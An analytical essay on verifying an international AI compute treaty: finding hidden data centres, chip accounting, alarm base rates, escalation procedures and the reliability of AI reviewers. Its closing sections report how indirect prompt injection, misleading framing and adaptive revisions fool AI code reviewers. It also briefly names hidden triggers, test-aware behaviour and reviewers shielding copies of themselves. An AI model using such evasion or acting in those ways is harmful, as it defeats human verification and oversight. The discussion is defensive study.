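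Human researchers usually start from text. Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, then confirms them with overhead images. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. When images alone fail, they use AI tools to search for documents that give a more precise address. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, and the organisation now estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 78%). That is well above the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. But a government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to announce it or publish its building permits, so researchers would lack their usual starting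 point.

Images have already contradicted official accounts of known data centres. In April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but aerial photographs taken in 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The Memphis case resembles treaty verification fairly closely, since outsiders counted equipment and compared the total with a written limit, but they already knew the location of the site.

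A verifying party can also use images to estimate a site's size. Epoch AI measures the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from a model fitted to hundreds of commercial products, and calculates

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, an estimate based on seven cooling towers came to 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. The method depends on recognising the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

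According to Epoch AI's analysis, an estimate of a data centre's power from images is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true power is probably between 71 and 140 megawatts. An operator who declared 100,000 chips and installed 130,000 would usually stay within that margin, so images can reveal an undeclared building much more easily than undeclared chips inside a declared one. Images taken during construction may help a little, because the foundations sometimes show where the rows of equipment will go.

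### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, and thermal cameras can detect some of that heat from outside the building. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a company's account of its own survey, describes a 50-megawatt data centre with a reported start date of October 2025. A drone's thermal camera showed the cooling units in place but uniformly cold, so the company concluded that the site was not yet running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that the firm's satellites can detect when a data centre starts operating. Both companies sell these services, and neither example tests whether thermal imaging can find hidden sites.

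Satellites are more useful than drones for searching a rival's territory, because a state can keep drones out of its airspace. SatVu launched its second thermal satellite in March 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. An AI system could compare repeated thermal images and flag a supposed warehouse that stays warm day and night. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that useful features would probably be visible at this resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

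Electricity records would give a more direct measurement if the verifying party could get them. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while data centres draw a high and nearly constant load. Software could learn the normal daily pattern for each type of customer and flag customers whose demand hardly changes. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. The verifying party would therefore have to check power readings against other evidence, such as images of the building.

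The larger difficulty is getting the records, which belong to utility companies in the suspected state. A government could use them to police its own territory, but a rival government would need the utilities' cooperation or a spy. A hidden site might also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, somewhat more than Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A state might therefore be able to power such a site covertly.

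Scher and Thiergart also report that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If this continued for five years, a site would need only about 12 megawatts to finish the reference run in a month, which is close to the limit of Clymer's classifier. An agreement would therefore have to bring existing chips under monitoring early and track newer ones from the factory.

Vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can reveal equipment underground, where cameras cannot see. But the sensors have to be near the suspected site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm suspicions. Scher and Thiergart add that such methods may not distinguish a data centre from other underground construction.

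### Counting the chips

The verifying party can also try to trace every AI chip that has been made. Suppose that factories have made 10 million, and that sales records, shipping documents and declarations account for 95% of them. The remaining 500,000 chips would be enough for five clusters of 100,000, each of which could complete the reference run of 10^26 operations in 29 days.

A violator willing to spend a year on the run would need far fewer chips. At 40% of peak speed, about 8,000 H100s would be enough, so the missing chips could support about 60 such runs at once. To rule out even one such run through chip accounting alone, the verifying party would have to trace 99.92% of all chips.

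The example is close to the real situation. Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million frontier chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it attributed about 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect about a million to remain untraced after further work, which is about 5% of all the frontier chips in the count.

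Most missing chips are probably broken, in a dealer's stock or recorded under a reseller's name, rather than in secret data centres. An AI system could match invoices, customs declarations and company reports that use different languages and different names for the same buyer. It could also look for chips that two companies have both reported. Each match would reduce the number of unexplained chips, but a false match could wrongly account for chips in a hidden cluster. Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show which building it is in.

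Frontier chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. The verifying party could partly check the totals by comparing their memory sales with the number of chips that TSMC reports, which would make it harder for one company to under-report production. Once every new chip is tracked from the factory to a monitored site, the search for hidden capacity only has to cover chips that existed when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible at present because so few factories can make the parts.

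### Purchases, jobs, papers and intercepts

Building a data centre also leaves records of orders for chips, transformers, generators and cooling units. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a system that tracks key nodes in AI infrastructure to detect preparations for large training runs. A language model could read tenders, permits and company filings to extract who bought what and for which address. American permits for backup generators, for example, often give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI already uses AI tools to find and search permit databases, though some of the work still needs a person. It publishes error estimates for its power calculations but not for these searches.

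The search should extend beyond well-known AI companies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer spent roughly $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all major technology companies, had as many chips. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who later started DeepSeek, spoke openly about the chips in interviews, so a system that read the Chinese press could have learned of them if it also read about finance.

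Investigators might also detect a secret project through the people it employs. Scher estimates that perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, which is few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. Financial records might reveal a secret project that is hiring them or renting chips. An AI system could combine job advertisements, conference programmes and author lists, and flag a group of specialists who all left public work at about the same time. There are many innocent reasons for that, such as moving to a company that does not publish.

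Nuclear inspectors already use this kind of evidence. Scher reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects and analyses open scientific literature for its safeguards work, and thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI research. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agency also has a team that analyses satellite images. These are good precedents for using the evidence, but they are not tests of how well software could replace the analysts. Scher expects literature monitoring to work mainly against people who break the rules openly, such as researchers who publish forbidden results because they object to the ban.

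An AI system could transcribe and translate intercepted communications and pick out the small part that an analyst should read. Intelligence agencies seldom publish how accurate their tools are, so outsiders cannot tell how much this would help. Messages between managers, suppliers and builders are probably a better target than the data centre's own traffic. The exchanges between chips that make training easy to recognise stay on the site's internal network, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that an operator could eliminate the weaker signs in external traffic.

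### How small a hidden site can be

Remote methods work less well on smaller sites, mainly because more buildings resemble them. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the running times for the reference rule, again at 40% of peak speed.

| H100s at one site | Approximate power | What is visible from outside | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 130 megawatts | Very large cooling and power equipment | 29 days |
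| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor cooling units | 80 years |

The cooling equipment explains the sharp change between the second and third rows. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller buildings do. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look unusual.

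Under the reference rule this is fairly good news, because one site that is too small to see would take years to do a forbidden run. The problem is much worse under the cap of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty, which 1,000 chips could exceed within a month. The figures also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

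A violator might also spread a training run over many small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the draft treaty had not dealt with this properly. The draft required registration of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and counted chips as one cluster if they were linked at more than 25 gigabits a second or worked together on a job. Training across many unregistered groups was therefore illegal, but inspectors who found one group could not easily prove that it belonged to a larger network.

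A MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training to larger scales. Based on the results, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the violator to use five times as many sites. The simulator covers scales that nobody has tried, so the actual increases could be larger or smaller.

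A single site is no easier to detect under the new limit, because a group of 16 H100s draws roughly 20 kilowatts, which no satellite or utility company would notice among ordinary businesses. To find such a network, MIRI relies on the number of sites it would need, which MIRI expects to be tens of thousands. Technicians would visit each one, and MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that none of them would talk. It also relies on an initial count that finds nearly all existing chips, and on short-notice inspections.

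### Research that fits on one server

A ban on research is much harder to police from a distance than a ban on large runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the total computation and hardware capacity used to develop each of 36 improvements to pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of these improvements, as would a cap on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2. This estimate is the basis for Scher's warning, described earlier, that monitors of large data centres could miss important research.

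Scher puts the corresponding total at about 10^21 operations, one hundred-thousandth of the reference run. Eight H100s could perform that many in under four days. They fit in one server and draw about 10 kilowatts, and Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable". MIRI's draft treaty would leave them unmonitored anyway, because its limit is 16 H100s.

The estimate counts innovations without weighing them by importance, and it covers only two families of models. It is also based on past work by researchers who already had large clusters and knew which problems mattered at scale. Barnett found that resource requirements doubled every year among innovations that used significant resources, so some research is becoming easier to see. Scher adds that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret group could develop a promising method on one server but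 would need a much bigger cluster to learn whether it works for a frontier model.

Remote search can support a treaty's ban on large runs, provided the threshold stays well above what small sites can do, but not a ban on small experiments. A state that accepted the second ban would have to depend on other evidence. It might reasonably aim to catch violators later, when they test a new method at scale. Until then, a secret group would still be improving its algorithms, which would make the ban on large runs harder to enforce as well.

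### Why the proposals still depend on people

People who work on a secret project know directly what analysts must infer from remote sensors. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation on its own. They treat satellite images and public information as supplements because these are less robust. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart judge that human intelligence could be ready in less than a year.

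Scher's model for whistleblower programmes is the American securities regulator's reward scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected in penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also offers anonymity and protection from retaliation. People who report on an authoritarian government risk much more than their careers, so Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors would also interview known researchers and officials about what they have been doing since the agreement began. An AI system might compare their answers with travel, employment and purchasing records and point out inconsistencies. Scher also mentions research into lie detection, but notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

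The value of these methods depends on how many people know the secret. If each person on a project independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report within a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. Assuming independence is generous, because a state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear.

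Human sources are also less likely to expose small sites. A training network spread across many sites needs many technicians, any of whom might report it, but a research group with a single server may consist of five friends. Scher thinks a legal ban would deter most such people. He guesses that worldwide effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also expects AI systems to take over much of the research. They are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and a project that relied on them would need fewer people who could report it.

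## How an alarm becomes a finding of violation

Classifiers, sealed reviewers and image searches all produce alarms, most of which will be false. A state that accused its rival after every alarm would soon wreck the agreement, but it cannot ignore alarms without giving up verification. Before accusing its rival, the verifying party has to check the evidence again, ask for explanations and decide how much doubt it can accept.

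### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a country's declared data centres log 1,000,000 job-hours, each an hour of work on one job, and 100 of them are prohibited. A classifier catches 99% of the prohibited job-hours and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, about 10,100 in all, so only about 1% of the alarms are real. The general formula is

P(violation | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

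where p is the share of job-hours that are prohibited, d is the chance of catching one, and f is the false alarm rate. Because p is only 0.0001, the alarms from permitted work swamp the real ones. The example is also generous, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the telemetry windows without training.

Overlooking p is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that it affects software for detecting computer intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a trial in which software for flagging malicious computer commands produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to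 the base rate. In the treaty example, f would have to be about one in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real, and one in 90,000 for nine-tenths to be real.

Collecting more kinds of data does not automatically help. As a system monitors more attributes, more innocent people match several of them by chance, according to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025). The same would happen in a search for hidden data centres, where some ordinary factory will happen to draw steady power, install new generators and buy cooling equipment.

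Grouping the alarms by job looks more promising. Suppose the million job-hours come from 10,000 jobs of 100 hours each, and one job is prohibited. If the classifier's mistakes are random, the prohibited job sets off about 99 alarms and an innocent job about one. The chance that at least one innocent job sets off ten or more is less than one in a thousand. But the mistakes probably aren't random, because a simulation that resembles training in one hour is likely to resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the 9,999 false alarms come from about 100 innocent jobs that the classifier misclassifies every hour, and again only about one suspicious job in a hundred is a violation.

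### Second checks and shared mistakes

A second check with the same error rates would leave 98 of the 99 real alarms and, if its errors are independent of the first check's, about 100 of the 9,999 false ones. About half the remaining alarms would be real. A third independent check would raise that share to 99%.

Test-ban monitoring uses a similar rule. The International Data Centre, which processes seismic signals for the treaty that would ban all nuclear tests, accepts a seismic event as valid only if three or more stations detect it, according to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021). The paper's estimate of how often false events arise assumes that false detections occur at random times. That assumption is more plausible for stations far apart than for two AI systems reading the same file.

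The benefit of a second check depends on how often it repeats the first check's false alarms.

| Chance that the second check repeats a false alarm | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 1% |

If the same model does both checks on the same records, the result will probably be close to the bottom row. Using another company's model may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

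The 60% does not match any row of the table, because it measures which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they failed on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable measure, r, which is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. For yes-or-no questions about permitted jobs, if two checks have equal false alarm rates, the chance that one repeats the other's false alarm is 2r/(1 + r). If r is only 5%, this chance is about 10%, which is enough to cut the share of alarms that are real from a half to about 9%.

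Negotiators could measure r before the agreement starts, using test jobs whose status both sides know. They should not let one model grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts mistakes it would also make.

After an alarm, a different kind of check is usually better than a second opinion on the same evidence. If a classifier flags a job because its power trace looks like training, inspectors can recompute part of the declared work. The recomputation doesn't use the power trace, so a misleading trace should not affect the result.

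### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for combining different kinds of evidence, which has six "largely independent" layers. To verify an agreement on its own, a layer would have to show that the declared records are true and complete, that the declared work follows the rules, and that there are no undeclared sites.

| Layer | Evidence | Weakness that another layer may share |
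|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Hardware from an untrusted supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Trusted computers needed for the analysis |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Physical readings, plus partial recomputation | Trusted computers needed for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports by staff | A small, loyal and closely watched team |
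| Interviews | Slips and inconsistencies | A small, loyal and closely watched team |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepts and cyber operations | A small, loyal and closely watched team |

The case for independence is strongest between the technical layers and the layers that rely on people, because tampering with a sensor does not stop an engineer from reporting a violation, and the tampering itself requires people who might talk. The case is weaker within each group. If one AI auditor interprets the evidence from all three technical layers, its blind spots affect all three. The layers that rely on people all become weaker if few people know the secret. The published contributor lists for GPT-4 and Gemini have 287 and 1,254 names, but Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams. It therefore seems safer to count the six layers as two fairly independent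 sources of evidence than as six. Baker and colleagues also expect that a state could circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, so for now an agreement would depend mostly on the layers that rely on people.

Layers of verification also cannot make up for a task that none of them does well. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will cheat where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a cheater would build a hidden site and face a 30% risk of being caught. Chips that block prohibited work would help with new hardware, but not with older chips that nobody has found.

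The verifying party must also decide how many layers have to agree. Suppose six independent layers each catch a violation half the time and each raise a false alarm 1% of the time. If one alarm is enough, the system catches 98% of violations, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. If two are required, it catches 89%, and the false alarm rate falls to about 0.15%. These figures would be worse if the layers shared errors. Still, it seems sensible to let an alarm from any layer open an inquiry but to require evidence of at least two kinds for an accusation.

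### From inquiry to accusation

How certain the verifying party needs to be depends on what it plans to do next. Let F be the harm of taking some step against an innocent state, and M the harm of failing to take it against a guilty one. The step is worthwhile if the probability p of a violation satisfies

p > F / (F + M)

Asking a polite question does little harm to an innocent state. If failing to question a guilty state would be 99 times as bad as questioning an innocent one, a 1% chance of a violation is enough to justify the question. Closing a data centre or making a public accusation requires much more certainty, which is a good reason to escalate in steps.

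The first and least demanding step is an automatic re-check. Software compares the alarm with other records, and a trusted machine recomputes part of the job. If this does not resolve the alarm, the verifying party asks for an explanation. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research in favour of standing commissions of experts for this purpose, because they can settle misunderstandings and technical breaches promptly. If the explanation is unconvincing, a focused investigation can sample more of the site's work and interview more of its staff. This takes up the operator's time, which gives honest operators a reason to keep tidy records.

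The next step is managed access, in which inspectors see the suspicious part of a site under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The War on the Rocks essay describes a hypothetical secretariat, governed jointly by the two states, that compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when the evidence suggests a breach. Baker and colleagues propose widening access gradually. First, the compliance tests could release more than a yes or no. The inspected party's own employees could then examine the declared material. The verifying party's staff would read the code itself only as a late resort.

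Inspectors need some right to insist on access. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections at any facility in a member state, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one. One explanation is that requesting an inspection is close to making an accusation. An AI agreement could make inspections politically easier by granting access automatically once two kinds of evidence agree. It could also define refusal as a breach, so that a state could not stop an investigation by declining to cooperate.

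A public accusation also requires evidence that other governments can examine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of equipment used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to distinguish types of missile by their neutron emissions. Trained experts could validate its measurements against objective standards. The paper argues that there is no equivalent for detecting harmful AI behaviour, and methods for interpreting a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An AI reviewer's verdict has a similar weakness. A recomputation that fails to reproduce the declared result, or a room full of undeclared chips, would be much more persuasive to a third country.

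Some evidence can only justify further investigation. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in ability, which might indicate forbidden research or training. But researchers cannot yet reliably predict how much ability a given amount of compute and data should produce, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

The verifying party must also decide whom to accuse, because a company might have broken the rule without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations on their computers or territory. A government that reports a company would be less suspect, while one that stays silent about a large run might be complicit.

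The parties should settle the consequences before anyone breaks the rules, and the War on the Rocks essay proposes that they agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and reciprocal non-compliance among the options. They also consider partial penalties for ambiguous cases, because a state might otherwise commit many small breaches, each with a plausible excuse.

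### Deciding before the run ends

A finding made after the model is finished can justify punishment, but it cannot undo the training, and the developer can copy the weights and start using them immediately. The reference rule makes this problem worse because an undeclared run breaks it only after passing 10^26 operations, which happens on the 29th day with 100,000 H100s. Until then, the operator can claim that it always intended to stop before the limit.

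Setting the inspectors' threshold at half the legal one would help. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer of this size for a different reason, to keep smaller violations in declared and undeclared work from adding up to a large one. The run would reach half the legal limit on about day 15. Suppose the inspectors check the site weekly, then need one day for a re-check, three for an explanation, seven for managed access and three for a decision. In the worst case, they would notice the run on day 22 and reach a finding on day 36, a week too late. Daily checks would bring the finding forward to day 30, still one day late. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting violations X times faster makes most methods cost about X times as much, and the extra speed has limited value once discussions between governments take longer than the checks.

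The alternative is to pause the work before reaching a finding, which Baker and colleagues include as an emergency measure. In the example, with daily checks, a pause could start when the explanation fails on about day 20, with the run about two-thirds complete. At the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for renting an H100, a ten-day pause at this site would cost about $48 million in lost computing. That is a small loss compared with a secret frontier model but a large one if the alarm is false, so the re-check and the explanation should come first.

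*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further. If its technical body judges that current methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off, even if nobody has proved a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete shutdown is reliable as a last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole monitored site from a single point. A hidden site can't be shut down this way until somebody finds it.

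Investigators have the least time at the largest sites. The same run would take 292 days on 10,000 H100s, long enough for a slow investigation, but a site that small is easier to hide.

### Sorting cases or deciding them

At every step, an AI system could either prepare the case for people or make the decision. The main argument for using AI to sort alarms is that people cannot read everything. If each alarm in the opening example took two hours to review, the 10,100 alarms would occupy about 11 people for a year. The 198 or so alarms left after an independent second check would take about 400 hours.

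In test-ban monitoring, software already produces a quick list of possible seismic events, which experts then review. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports that experts rejected more than 58% of the automatically detected events in its dataset. They had learned, for example, to be suspicious when a station that should have detected an event recorded nothing.

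Human review can also become the bottleneck. *International Data Centre* (2012) compares the centre's reviewed list of events with the output of a more sensitive detection method, which produced about 5,000 candidate events. Analysts could not examine them all, so they reviewed a selection. From one group of 109 candidates, they built 38 new events that met the centre's criteria. An official list can therefore miss real events even after expert review, so a treaty inspectorate would need to examine a random sample of the jobs its software did not flag.

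One argument for letting AI decide is speed, since a decision in minutes would fit easily within a 29-day run. Another is secrecy. Baker and colleagues note that fixed software tests require foresight that is hard to achieve, while human auditors can adapt their questions but learn secrets along the way. An AI auditor could adapt too, and its memory could then be wiped. Politicians would also find it harder to delay automatic decisions. A government might want to overlook a violation to preserve the treaty, or exaggerate one to justify leaving.

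The same speed makes mistakes damaging. In the opening example, chips that lock whenever a classifier raises an alarm would have stopped about 9,999 permitted job-hours to prevent 99 prohibited ones. An operator who finds an input that fools the judge could also use it repeatedly, with no person there to notice. Even for technical enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action, and MIRI's draft treaty gives the power to disable chips to a council that would initially consist of the United States and China.

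The case for automation is strongest where mistakes are easy to reverse. Software could order a re-check or a larger sample by itself, but people should decide on access, shutdowns and accusations. Scher favours a similar arrangement for reviewing code and model traffic, in which people review material only when needed. This also limits how many secrets they see.

### Three inspections or seven

Better technology would not settle how much uncertainty a state should tolerate. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. According to the War on the Rocks essay, Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept,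 and neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also offered opportunities for spying.

Seismology could not have settled the argument, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 ambiguous tremors occur in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55% chance. A government that thinks a 28% risk of exposure would deter its rival can accept three. A government that fears a decisive secret advance might consider seven too few. In the formula above, the two governments disagree about M, which seismographs cannot measure.

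The number of inspections was one obstacle, and the two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only the large runs that they can verify and leave small experiments unrestricted.

Comparisons across treaties also suggest that politics matters a great deal. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, compared with 59 for the START I nuclear treaty. The team attributes such exceptions mainly to the politics of each negotiation. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, partly in a two-day workshop,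 so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Wan and colleagues found the strictest verification mostly in treaties between Washington and Moscow, where each side had the incentive and the power to demand it.

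## What the verifying system must be able to do and to resist

Negotiators can agree on how many inspections to hold and how much doubt to accept. If an AI system does part of the verification, they also need reasons to believe its answers. Trustworthiness involves at least six requirements, and a system may meet some but not others.

| Demand | What a failure might look like under the reference rule | How to test for it |
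|---|---|---|
| Competence at the task | The reviewer reads code that continues an earlier training run and reports a fresh start | Cases with known answers |
| Resistance to misleading material | Text planted in the code persuades the reviewer to pass it | Experts who try to fool the reviewer |
| No hidden loyalties or triggers | The reviewer passes any file that contains a certain phrase | Searches of its weights, training data and behaviour |
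| No retention or leaks | The reviewer's answers reveal a trade secret | Counting the possible answers and inspecting the hardware |
| No shielding of other AI systems | The reviewer passes violations that a copy of itself wrote | The same violations from different authors |
| Stability across versions | An update changes the verdict on an unchanged file | Repeating every test on every version |

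Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to subvert verification. Such a state would search for the reviewer's worst case and exploit it, so average performance is a weak guide.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Inspectors can measure a reviewer's competence with cases whose answers they already know, but the number of cases limits what they can conclude. If a reviewer gets n cases right without an error, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A reviewer that catches all 60 test violations probably misses fewer than 5% of violations. In the earlier example with a million job-hours, half the alarms would be real if the false alarm rate were one in 10,000. To show a rate that low, the reviewer would have to judge about 30,000 permitted jobs without a false alarm. These calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the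 real ones, which a cheating state would try to prevent.

Published error rates for AI code reviewers are much worse than that. *SWR-Bench* (2025) tested them on real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. It scored them by F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

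The best overall score was 19%. Many of the benchmark's problems are matters of opinion, and the tools did better on changes to what a program does. But the team also examined 100 false alarms about program behaviour and traced them to misread intentions, missing context and, in 13% of cases, unfamiliarity with the project's conventions. A sealed reviewer reading a rival laboratory's code for the first time would have the same trouble.

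Recall matters most for catching violations. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested review over several rounds of changes and found consistently low recall for defects whose evidence emerges gradually. A training run split across several innocent-looking jobs would pose a similar problem.

AI reviewers do better when the question is narrow. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) gave language models the warnings from a conventional bug-finding tool and asked which were real. The best method was right 93% to 94% of the time, but its recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect, so people still had to check some cases. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), five models judged whether short programs met a specification. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6% to 7% of the faulty programs. The models also rejected many correct programs, and more elaborate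 prompts made this worse. A treaty inspectorate might prefer rejecting correct programs to accepting faulty ones, but it would then have to deal with the false alarms.

The strongest models of autumn 2026 would probably beat these scores, but none of the studies tested a task like judging whether a program implements a new training method.

### Instructions planted in the inspected files

A language model reads instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an inspected party can hide instructions in the files it hands over. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it already happens outside treaties. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 such attacks on GitHub, the main public code-sharing site. Rowstron concedes that a reviewer could avoid reading such text only by doing its job less well, and relies on the signed record to preserve evidence of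 the attempt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted only if it made the model do something harmful and hid this from the user. Every model proved vulnerable, with success rates between 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

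A 0.5% success rate is still a risk if an evader can practise. Successes rose in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so the attackers were not running out of ideas. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an evader would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 140 attempts and a 99% chance within about 920.

Other studies report much higher attack success rates. The average was 19.6% of runs in *INFUSE* (2026), and rates against AI coding editors were 66.9% to 84.1% in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025). The figures are not comparable, because the contest counted every attempt, including poor ones, and coding editors can run commands on a computer. Low rates can also mislead. One model's rate in *INFUSE* was 3.2% because a spending limit cut its runs short.

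A sealed reviewer that can only give a verdict leaves an evader fewer targets, but the evader can still succeed by getting a false verdict. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tested two commercial reviewers on code changes with known security flaws. Claude Code rejected 94% of them and CodeRabbit 81%. When an AI system helped present the changes misleadingly, they approved 47% and 44%, respectively, on the first try. Ready-made ways of biasing the reviewers gave no significant advantage and sometimes made them more suspicious.

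The evader also learns from the reviewer's replies. In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026), evaders revised 159 flawed changes after each rejection. They got 11.9% through when they saw only the verdict, 15.7% when they also saw which part of the code the reviewer had flagged, and 20.8% with the full explanation. Rowstron's design withholds the explanation from the verifying party, which protects secrets. But it gives the inspected party the whole record of the auditor's reasoning, which helps with appeals but would also show a cheating state how to do better next time. A neutral body could hold the record instead and release it only in a dispute.

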